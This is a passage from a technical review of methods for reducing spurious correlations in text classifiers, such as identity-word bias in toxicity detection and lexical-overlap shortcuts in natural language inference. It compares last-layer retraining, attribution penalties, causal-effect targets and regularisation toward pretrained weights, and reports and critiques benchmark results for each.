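A trainer who can tag only a few examples can first fine-tune the whole model in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns each comment into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in BERT Base. The trainer draws the same number of comments from every group and fits a new linear classifier to their embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in 2022. It works if the fine-tuned model has learned features that serve the intended rule but gives them too little weight in its last layer.

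With few tagged comments, even this small layer can overfit. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, try to prevent that by also using examples without group labels. An early version of their paper calls the method DISPEL. For a chosen share $\alpha$ of the larger, untagged set, it replaces a comment's embedding $z$ with

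$$\tilde z = (1-s)\,z + s\,z',$$

where $z'$ is the embedding of a random comment with the same label from the small balanced set, and $s$ sets how much of it to mix in. The trainer then fits the last layer to the mixed set. On the 16 subgroups of CivilComments, with all examples drawn from the training data, Xue and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Tagged comments per subgroup | DFR | DISPEL |
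|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.9% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| As many as the smallest subgroup allows | 65.0% | 70.1% |

DISPEL does about as well with five tagged comments per subgroup, at most 80 in total, as with the largest balanced set. Xue and colleagues used more group labels than that, however, because they also relied on worst-group accuracy on tagged validation comments to choose $\alpha$ and $s$ and to decide when to stop training.

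### The cost of validation labels

Group labels in the validation data can matter more than group labels in training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method got worse, by 10 to 24 points averaged over two text and two image benchmarks. Group DRO lost 15 points. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, found the same on a reduced version of CivilComments. With the same training loss, plain fine-tuning had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% when they chose its settings without group labels and 67.4% when they used group-labelled validation data.

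A score from a method that uses group-tagged validation data is a poor guide for someone who has only a hundred labelled examples in total. The effort of tagging depends on the cue. A program can easily find four negation words in all of MNLI, while crowd workers had to tag the identities in CivilComments. Methods that need only a sentence about the task avoid this tagging in training, but their users still need some tagged data to measure worst-group accuracy.

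### A group with no examples

If the training set has no counterexamples in a group, group DRO cannot calculate a loss for that group and reweighting has no examples to weight. LaBonte and colleagues warn that their findings probably do not apply to this case.

Xue and colleagues removed every harmless comment that mentions Black people from the CivilComments training set. This left three groups: toxic comments that mention Black people, toxic comments that don't, and harmless comments that don't. Among comments that mention Black people, BERT correctly classified 97.2% of the toxic ones but only 17.3% of the harmless ones after five epochs of plain fine-tuning.

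DISPEL mixed the embeddings of 100 toxic comments that mention Black people into the rest of the training data. Unlike in the ordinary version of this mixing, a harmless comment can receive part of a toxic comment's embedding and keep its label "harmless". The mixture acts as an artificial counterexample because it contains the cue, a mention of Black people, without the "toxic" label that always went with it. The mixture also contains some toxic content, but toxic and harmless comments receive the same kind of addition, so the addition does not help to predict the label.

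| Training after the group was removed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.9% | 90.7% |
| Group DRO | 18.4% | 90.0% |
| DFR on the three remaining groups | 18.2% | 90.2% |
| Last layer retrained on the whole biased set | 21.8% | 91.0% |
| Last layer retrained on the 100 comments alone | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| DISPEL | 62.8% | 91.6% |

DISPEL is usually compared with group DRO, which scored 18.4%, although retraining on the whole biased set did slightly better. DISPEL beat both by more than 40 points, and average accuracy did not fall. The 100 comments are useless by themselves because they all have the same label, so a classifier can fit them by marking nearly everything as toxic.

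Leaving out every example with the cue would not have the same effect. Xue and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, further training on data without the cue leaves the cue's weight unchanged, because the gradient has no component along a feature that never appears. Training on the mixed data drives that weight to zero.

In this test, DISPEL required no balanced set or real counterexamples for training, but the cue had to be known in advance and 100 examples of it had to be tagged. The method may also have required counterexamples for validation. Xue and colleagues do not say whether they removed the missing group from the validation data too, and if they kept it, they could have used it to choose the mixing settings. They tested only one identity, and the model still misclassified more than a third of the worst group's comments. They also did not train a comparison model with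 the missing comments restored, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance the mixing recovered.

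## Penalising reliance on listed words

A trainer who has a list of identity words can add a term to the loss that grows whenever the model uses one of those words as evidence of toxicity. A program can find the words, so nobody has to tag comments by group. The term applies to every comment, toxic or harmless, that contains a listed word, so it still works when the training set has no counterexamples. Liu and Avci tested this idea on the Wikipedia comments. They wanted to make a toxicity classifier ignore identity words and to help it learn from few examples by pointing it towards toxic words.

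### Measuring what a word contributes

The added term needs a number for each word's contribution to a prediction, called its attribution. Liu and Avci used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It compares the comment with a baseline, an uninformative input for which the model's prediction is uncertain. A neural network represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), so one can move in a straight line from the baseline's numbers, $x'$, to the comment's numbers, $x$. The attribution of the $i$th number is

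$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability of toxicity and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the comment. The integral is the average slope of $f$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance travelled. In practice, the computer averages the slope at 50 points. Adding up the results for all the numbers in a word's vector gives the word's attribution.

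Averaging helps because the slope at the comment can be misleading. Suppose a one-word comment moves the probability from 0.50 at the baseline to 0.99. The slope is close to zero at 0.99, but integrated gradients still gives the word an attribution of 0.49. In general, the attributions of all the words add up to the difference between the predictions for the comment and the baseline. If training pushes one word's attribution down, either the prediction changes or the attributions of other words rise.

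### The penalty for one identity word

Liu and Avci give each listed word a target attribution and add the squared distance from the target to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $t_i$ is its target, which is 0 for identity words. Words not on the list add nothing to the sum.

Their classifier was a small convolutional network, not a language model, with filters two, three or four words wide. Its word vectors started from random values, so it learned about words only from the training comments. After ordinary training, it gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. The mean attribution of "gay" on the test set was 0.272, while the average for the whole vocabulary was close to zero.

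With a target of 0, an attribution of 0.272 gives a penalty of $0.272^2$, or about 0.074, which is small next to the cross-entropy of 0.693 for a 50/50 prediction. But Liu and Avci set $\lambda$ to $10^6$, the value that gave the best F1 on the validation data, which raises the penalty to about 74,000. The attribution has to fall to 0.001 before the penalty drops to 1. A penalty this strong practically prevents the model from using the word. After training with it, the mean attribution of "gay" was 0.000, and the two sentences received 14.1% and 14.4%.

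### Results on toxic comments

Liu and Avci compared the penalty with two simpler methods. One multiplied the loss by ten for every comment that contained an identity word, and the other replaced all identity words with the same placeholder. They also took a classifier that had finished ordinary training and trained it with the penalty for only a couple of epochs. The table gives averages over five runs.

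| Training | F1, original test set | AUC, original test set | AUC, templates | FPED, templates | FNED, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.948 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Tenfold weight | 0.739 | 0.953 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added afterwards | 0.720 | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

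On the template sentences, the penalty almost eliminated the differences in error rates between identity words and raised AUC from 0.885 to 0.952. Scores on the original data did not fall. The placeholder also made the error rates equal, but it greatly reduced F1, probably because it discards information that the classifier can use. The tenfold weight did not reduce the bias, because it increases the weight of toxic and harmless comments alike and so leaves the link between identity words and toxicity as strong as before.

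The change on real comments was much smaller. Among test comments with identity words, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the comments, and F1 rose only from 0.692 to 0.697. These comments have the same bias as the training data, so testing on them may understate the benefit. Even so, a near-perfect result on templates is weak evidence of a large improvement for users.

Training took 30 minutes with the penalty and one minute without it, on the same V100 graphics card. The penalty is computed from gradients, so each update needs the gradient of a gradient, at 50 points along the line. With 10 points, training took six minutes. Half an hour is acceptable for a small network, but a thirtyfold increase would be a serious obstacle for a large language model.

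### Toxic words and scarce data

For the second aim, Liu and Avci reversed the penalty by listing toxic words and giving them a target of 1. They trained on 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. The smallest set had about 957 comments, of which roughly 93 would be toxic.

Listed words cannot always all reach the target attribution of 1, because attributions add up to a difference between two probabilities. Two insults in one comment can both have an attribution of 1 only if other words have negative attributions. The target is better understood as a way to keep pushing attributions up. With 5% of the data, it raised the mean attribution of "moron" from 0.002 to 0.462, but with 1%, the mean rose only from −0.002 to 0.044.

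The penalty improved test accuracy by a wide margin with 1% and 5% of the data, but the gain shrank as the data grew because the ordinary classifier was starting to learn the toxic words by itself. By 10%, its attribution for "moron" had reached 0.077.

A simple rule that marks a comment as toxic if it contains any word on the list needs no training. At the smallest training set sizes, it did better than both classifiers, which overtook it only with more data. A trainer with very few examples could therefore have used the list directly. The comparison is also hard to interpret because it uses accuracy, and a classifier that never flags anything would score about 90%. Liu and Avci chose $\lambda$ for these runs on the validation set. Unless they shrank that set as well, it had more than 30 times as many labelled comments as the smallest training set.

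### When a listed word carries meaning

Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty makes the classifier disregard an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult. The problem also arises when the group name is not itself an insult, because many attacks on a group depend on the name and another word together, and integrated gradients splits the credit between them. Suppose a model's toxicity score is $0.8uv$, where $u$ indicates a group name, $v$ indicates a dehumanising word, and both run from 0 to 1. If both words are present, integrated gradients assigns 0.4 to each. The name alone adds nothing to the score, which is what the trainer wants, but a target of zero attribution for the name still penalises the model.

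Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that zero is often the wrong target for a feature's learned effect. In their example, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review misleads a model if the rest of the review is plainly negative, but helps if the text is ambiguous. They propose estimating the feature's causal effect on the label, meaning the average change in the label if one added the feature and left the rest of the text alone. Training then pulls the model's learned effect towards that estimate.

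### Estimating the effect of a word

The difficulty is that each comment exists only with the word or only without it, and the two kinds of comment differ in other ways. Suppose a dataset has 200 comments, and violent comments are more likely to contain "kill":

| Rest of the comment | Contains "kill" | Comments | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | Yes | 90 | 72 |
| Violent | No | 10 | 6 |
| Calm | Yes | 10 | 3 |
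| Calm | No | 90 | 9 |

Among violent comments, 80% of those with the word are toxic, compared with 60% of those without it. Among calm comments, the figures are 30% and 10%. The word's effect is therefore 20 percentage points in both groups. But across all comments, 75% of those with the word are toxic, compared with 15% of those without it, so a direct comparison would put the effect at 60 points.

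A classifier trained on these data can make the same mistake. To correct it, Bansal and Sharma use what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(X_i,1) - g(X_i,0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(X_i,T_i)\,\big[Y_i - g(X_i,T_i)\big].$$

$T_i$ is 1 if comment $i$ contains the word and 0 if it does not, $X_i$ is the rest of the comment, $Y_i$ is the label (1 for toxic), and $g$ is the classifier's prediction. The first sum estimates the word's effect from the classifier's predictions. The second adds up the classifier's errors, each multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ that is large in magnitude for unusual combinations of word and context. In the standard version, the weight is $1/P(T=1 \mid X)$ for a comment with the word and $-1/P(T=0 \mid X)$ for one without it.

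Suppose the classifier uses only the word "kill" and predicts 0.75 or 0.15. The first sum then gives 0.60. For the ten calm comments with the word, the prediction is too high by 0.45 on average and the weight is 10, so they contribute −45. The ten violent comments without the word also contribute −45. The other 180 comments contribute only +10. The total is −80, or −0.40 per comment, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 0.20. Nearly all of the correction comes from the 20 comments that break the usual pattern. A small training set may have no such comments, in which case the method can't correct the estimate.

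The standard weights also become unstable if a probability is close to zero, as it often is in text. "Kill" hardly ever occurs in a comment about a happy event, so a single such comment could get a weight in the thousands. Bansal and Sharma avoid estimating the probabilities and train a model to output the weight directly. A result called the Riesz representation theorem guarantees that there is an ideal weight function $\alpha_R$ with the property

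$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_R(X,T) f(X,T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(X,1) - f(X,0)]$$

for any suitable function $f$. The aim is to make $\alpha$ as close as possible to $\alpha_R$, that is, to minimise $\mathbb{E}[(\alpha_R - \alpha)^2]$. Expanding the square gives a constant, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha_R\alpha]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]$. The theorem turns the middle term into something one can compute without knowing $\alpha_R$, which leaves the training loss

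$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(X,T)^2 - 2\big(\alpha(X,1) - \alpha(X,0)\big)\big].$$

To check the estimates, Bansal and Sharma put an artificial marker word in front of 7,000 comments from CivilComments and changed the labels so that the marker had a known effect. In the hardest case, the effect was 0.5 and only 1% of the comments, about 70, broke the link between the marker and the rest of the text. With BERT, the classifier's own estimate was off by 0.20, the estimate using standard weights by 0.47 and the estimate using learned weights by 0.01. With the smaller DistilBERT, the estimate using learned weights was off by 0.16, so learned weights are not reliable in a case this extreme.

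### Zero effect or estimated effect

Given an estimate $\tau$, the trainer could add a penalty of $(f(X,1) - f(X,0) - \tau)^2$ for each comment, where $f$ is now the final classifier's prediction. Bansal and Sharma create extra training examples instead, because that is easier to optimise at scale. They copy a comment that lacks the word and insert the word into the copy. They keep the label if it is "toxic" and change it to "toxic" with probability $\tau/P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{no word})$ if it is "harmless". In the example above, this probability is 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, which raises the toxic share of the copies from 15% to 35%, the intended 20-point increase. For comments that contain the word, they do the reverse. The copies count a tenth as much as the originals in the loss.

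They tested this with BERT on two filtered datasets. The first had 5,000 comments in which "kill" was strongly correlated with toxicity, and the word's estimated effect was 0.16. The second had 1,354 IMDB film reviews in which a marker replaced any rating of 7, 8 or 9. The marker predicted the sentiment correctly 90% of the time, and its estimated effect was 0.53. The table shows accuracy on the examples where the cue misleads the model, the unweighted average accuracy over the four combinations of label and cue, and accuracy on the whole test set.

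| Training | Harmless with "kill" | Four-group average | All comments | Negative with high rating | Four-group average | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.8% | 65.2% | 79.4% | 5.8% | 56.3% | 89.0% |
| Target: zero effect | 11.6% | 65.9% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 68.0% | 89.3% |
| Target: estimated effect | 10.1% | 66.3% | 79.7% | 15.3% | 63.4% | 89.4% |
| Cue removed from the text | 15.2% | 66.0% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
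| Group DRO | 44.9% | 67.1% | 73.2% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 82.3% |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the estimated effect offers the best balance between overall accuracy and accuracy across groups, but the evidence for preferring it to zero is weak. On the comments, the two targets differ by less than a point on both averages, over three runs. On the reviews, zero is 4.6 points better on the four-group average and practically equal overall. A variant with the standard weights and a lower estimated effect of 0.45 did better than either, at 71.2%. Overall accuracy also favours some reliance on the cue, because the test set has the same correlation as the training set. With either target, the model still misclassified about nine in ten harmless comments that contained "kill".

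In CivilComments, the estimated effect of "guys" is near zero, as one would expect, and that of "racist" is 0.15. But the estimate is 0.22 for "gay" and 0.13 for "black". Bansal and Sharma suggest that the people who labelled the comments may have been biased. If so, a model trained towards these estimates would learn the labellers' bias. The method can estimate how a word affects the labels, but not whether that effect is justified. The estimate is a sensible target for a rating in a film review. For identity words, a trainer who believes that naming a group should not count as toxic has good reason to set the target to zero instead, which Bansal and Sharma allow.

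An estimated target does not fully answer the objection about insults either, because it is one average for all contexts. The penalty above would therefore push a friendly remark and an attack by the same amount. Distinguishing the two requires a measure that treats a word alone differently from the same word combined with others.

### Averaging over contexts in BERT

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried such a measure on hate speech. Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), masks a group name and records how far the hate score falls. It then replaces the words around the name with alternatives from a language model, repeats the test and averages the results:

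$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big],$$

where $s$ is the hate score and $x \setminus w$ is the text with the word $w$ masked. The loss gains a term $\alpha \sum \phi(w)^2$ over the listed names, with $\alpha$ as the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier model with a score of $0.8uv$, masking the name in an attack lowers the score by 0.8. If only 5% of the sampled contexts contain a dehumanising word, the average fall is 0.04. The penalty is then 0.0016 instead of 0.64, which barely discourages the model from using the combination. A model that reacts to the name in every context still receives the full penalty.

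Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that mention one of 25 group words. They assumed that none were hate speech, so accuracy on these articles is 100% minus the false positive rate. For Stormfront, they used 10 words and 5,000 articles. The table gives averages over ten runs.

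| Training | F1, Gab | Accuracy on news, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | Accuracy on news, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Masking without sampled contexts, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1 | 89.4% | 53.8 | 95.4% |
| SOC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| SOC, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

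For the Gab model, the stronger SOC penalty cut false alarms on news from 22% to 10%. Removing the names did nearly as well on that test but lost more F1 on hate speech, mainly because the model missed more of it. The version without sampled contexts also had a lower F1, which fits the argument that this version penalises useful combinations. The differences in F1 are not much larger than the variation between runs, so they support that argument only weakly.

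The method also needed much less compute than integrated gradients. An epoch took about 20 minutes with SOC and 13 minutes with simple masking, compared with five minutes for plain fine-tuning.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran most of the experiments with the original code and got mixed results. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty again raised F1 (from 60.1 to 64.2) and accuracy on news (from 70.5% to 74.6%), although all these scores were lower than the original ones. On Stormfront, the stronger penalty slightly lowered accuracy on news, from 91.9% to 90.9%. They also added a Twitter dataset, where SOC raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4. Reduced reliance on group names is unlikely to explain such a large gain, since removing the names did not raise F1.

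### Performance on other kinds of text

The news articles come from a different source than the training posts, but they contain no hate speech, so a model can do well on them simply by flagging less. Kennedy and colleagues also tested each model on the platform it was not trained on. With the stronger SOC penalty, F1 rose from 53.8 to 56.8 for the model trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but fell from 42.8 to 39.2 for the model trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront.

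More recent work mostly penalises a model for failing to rely on words that people marked as reasons for the label, called human rationales. This is closer to the toxic-word experiment than to ignoring identity words. Many of these methods act on attention, the weights with which a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and current language models) combines information from different words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applied an attention penalty to four transformers of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 tasks. The penalty improved average F1 on only six to eight tasks, depending on the model. When the task was to recognise arguments on topics absent from the training data, BERT's F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics, but none of the other three models improved on the new topics. Each result is based on three runs.

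Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, give a likely reason for such inconsistent results. They trained a 2020 transformer, BigBird-RoBERTa, to classify the sentiment of short film reviews and tested it on four other sets of reviews, with 15 runs per method. A penalty on attention in the top layer raised the average Macro F1 on those sets from 90.1 to 91.0, partly because fewer runs performed very badly. A penalty on input times gradient, a simpler method related to integrated gradients, raised it only to 90.4.

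They then used other attribution methods to check whether the model had come to rely on the marked words. In top-layer attention, the chance that a marked word ranked above an unmarked one rose from 36% to 79%. According to DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers, that chance stayed at about 58%. The model had satisfied the penalty in the top layer, the only layer the penalty measured, but still used other words in the layers below.

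Ferreira and colleagues made the model rely more on the marked words by requiring a very low penalty on a measure that covers the whole network. The average Macro F1 on the other review sets then fell to 88.1 with a measure that combines attention across layers, and to 82.0 with input times gradient. Since greater reliance on the marked words made the model worse on new kinds of text, it cannot explain the small gains from the weaker penalty. They tested only one model and one task, and sentiment often depends on more of the text than a few marked words, so the result does not rule out a benefit from ignoring an irrelevant cue.

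Bias can also fall on one measure and rise on another. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT's attention to match the words that people had marked in hateful and offensive posts from *HateXplain*. The overlap between the model's attention and the marked words rose from 0.13 to 0.54. BNSP AUC rose from 0.757 with ordinary BERT to 0.835, so the model was less likely to score toxic posts about a group too low. But Subgroup AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.714, so the model became worse at separating toxic from harmless posts about the same group. BPSN AUC, the measure most sensitive to false alarms over group names, hardly changed (0.709 to 0.718). The penalty applied only to toxic posts, so it did not directly train the model on harmless mentions of groups.

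Another weakness is that a gradient describes the model only at one point. If a prediction depends on a cue's strength $s$ through $s^2$, the gradient at $s = 0$ is zero, but the prediction changes by 1 when $s$ reaches 1. Integrated gradients checks more points, though all of them lie on one line. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient anywhere in a small region around each training example:

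$$\max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\xi$ is a small change to the irrelevant features. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so they approximate it, for example by trying random changes. They report about 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods of this kind, on benchmarks that include images and text. Marking the irrelevant features in a fifth of the training examples was enough.

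## Using the pretrained model as the prior

Attribution penalties need someone to mark which words should or shouldn't count. Using the pretrained model as the prior avoids this step. The model has learned from a wide range of text, so it may already handle many counterexamples to a spurious correlation correctly. The trainer may then only have to keep fine-tuning from undoing this, for example by penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained state.

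### What a few hundred examples can undo

*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama et al., 2021) compares models before and after fine-tuning. It turns each pair of sentences into a text with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." The model's probabilities for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the gap stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The model learned to fill gaps during pretraining, so it can be scored without any fine-tuning.

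They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples of each size. The training data came from MNLI, SNLI (another inference dataset) and Quora question pairs. Each dataset has a challenge set of text pairs that share their words but can differ in meaning, such as HANS for MNLI. PAWS, the challenge set for question pairs, includes "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped. The table gives median scores with 512 examples per label, using F1 for the question pairs and PAWS and accuracy for the rest.

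| Training | MNLI | HANS | Question pairs | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Penalty on distance | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

Plain fine-tuning raised every score on the ordinary test sets but lowered every score on the challenge sets. On the lexical-overlap counterexamples in HANS, median accuracy fell below 10%. Three other pretrained models also ended at about 50% on HANS.

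The damage depended more on the number of examples than on the length of training. With 32 examples per label, accuracy on the counterexamples dropped in the early epochs and then levelled off, even when training ran for 50 epochs. Tu and colleagues' count implies that the 1,536 MNLI pairs in the largest sample would include only about three full-overlap counterexamples, so a larger sample mostly adds examples that support the shortcut.

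However, "destroyed knowledge" is a strong description of this. Before fine-tuning, the model was right on only 51% of MNLI pairs and was less than 13 points above chance on HANS. Some of its apparent robustness may come from having no firm rule for the task.

### A penalty for moving the weights

To limit the damage, Utama and colleagues used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{data} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

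where $\theta_i$ is a weight of the model, $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value and $\lambda$ is 5,000. Because the distances are squared, moving one weight by 0.02 costs as much as moving four weights by 0.01 each. The share $\alpha$ rises during training and passes 0.5 after 60% of the steps, so the pull towards the pretrained weights is strongest at the start. The formula simplifies elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. The original method protects important weights more than others, but finding them requires data from the old task.

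The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but only about a third of the loss on the other two challenge sets. It lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 1.6 points. Freezing the first 18 layers did slightly better on HANS, but it lowered the MNLI score much more and left the Scramble Test score worse than after plain fine-tuning.

The effect was largest with 32 examples per label, where the penalty raised accuracy on the lexical-overlap counterexamples by 41 points. It also lowered accuracy on the matching entailments by 15 points and on MNLI by 5.6, so part of the gain came from the model predicting "entailment" less often.

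### Larger models can improve with fine-tuning

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found evidence that fine-tuning does not always have this effect. They fine-tuned seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on up to 128 natural language inference examples and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The smallest models followed the earlier pattern, improving on ordinary test examples but still scoring low on HANS. In the larger models, HANS accuracy rose with the number of training examples.

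They also compared fine-tuning with putting the same number of labelled examples in the prompt, which does not change the weights. With 16 examples from RTE, a small inference dataset, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on HANS than the prompted one. At 30 billion parameters, the two scored about the same.

These results depend partly on when training stops. After training on 16 MNLI examples, the final version of a model usually did badly on HANS, even if an earlier version had done well. Choosing the version by its score on ordinary pairs worked only for the largest models, but Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random HANS pairs were enough to identify the good versions. Large models can still fail. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 MNLI pairs, and it got most of the HANS counterexamples wrong.

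### How words drift towards a label

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied how fine-tuning affects individual words. They took 50,000 Amazon reviews and 50,000 comments from the Jigsaw data, then filtered them so that single words perfectly predicted the label. Every remaining review with "book" was positive, every one with "movie" was negative, and every comment with "people" was toxic. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the filtered data.

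To compute a vector for a word, they gave the model that word alone and averaged the last layer's output. They then found its neighbours, the words whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", while the neighbours of "people" had changed from words like "women" and "group" to words like "stupidity" and "idiots". A classifier that uses these vectors can hardly distinguish the spurious cue from a real sign of a bad review or an insult.

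Their spuriousness score measures the drift:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta_0}) - f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta})\right|.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta_0}$ and $\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta}$ are the word's $i$th nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, $K$ is 100, and $f^*$ is the probability that a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data assigns to one of the two labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, "movie" scored 67.4 and "people" 28.7. "Film", which the filter had not tied to a label, scored 0.03. After training on unfiltered data, "movie" scored 0.09 and "people" 2.8.

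Chew and colleagues tested four ways to limit the drift:

- **Frozen model:** train only the classifier on top.
- **Output penalty:** add the cosine distance between each word's current output vector and its pretrained one.
- **Weight penalty:** add $\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, the same squared distance that Utama and colleagues used.
- **Prompt tuning:** freeze the model and train the classifier together with a short series of vectors that act as an artificial prompt.

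They measured accuracy on test data with the planted cue and on unfiltered test examples that contain at least one of the cue words. The table shows averages over three runs and also includes DFR, which trains the last layer on unfiltered data.

| Training | Reviews with planted cue | Unfiltered reviews | Comments with planted cue | Unfiltered comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
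| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Output penalty | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Weight penalty | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| DFR with all the unfiltered data | 93.4% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The weight penalty came within 1.3 points of the model trained on unfiltered comments and did better than DFR, which had seen unfiltered data. This suggests that plain fine-tuning had damaged the features as well as the last layer.

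Drift doesn't explain all the differences between the methods. The frozen model has a spuriousness score of zero by construction, yet it was the weakest of the four, presumably because a classifier can still learn to react to the pretrained vector for "movie". The weight penalty was more accurate than the output penalty even though it allowed more drift in "movie" (4.8 against 2.3).

The experiment also provides little evidence about small training sets, because even the filtered data contained many thousands of examples. For the two penalties, Chew and colleagues set the weight to 15,000 after comparing accuracy with and without the planted cue, but a trainer who has no counterexamples cannot measure accuracy without the cue.

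The score can also help to find unknown spurious cues, using the fine-tuned model itself as the reference classifier. In the unfiltered comments, human annotators agreed that half of the ten highest-scoring words were spurious. One was "Canada", whose neighbours had changed from other countries to insults. But "racist" was a neighbour of "black" even before fine-tuning, so keeping "black" in its original position would preserve that association. Chew and colleagues leave biases from pretraining outside the scope of their method.

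### Correlations the model starts with

A model downloaded for fine-tuning has often already been trained on instructions, which can add other shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one in which a sentence's grammatical pattern becomes tied to its subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. For instance, sentences that linked a place to its country followed the same part-of-speech pattern as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

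The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject area. When the words in the usual pattern were replaced with others of opposite meaning, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. The smaller models behaved similarly, so greater size did not remove the problem.

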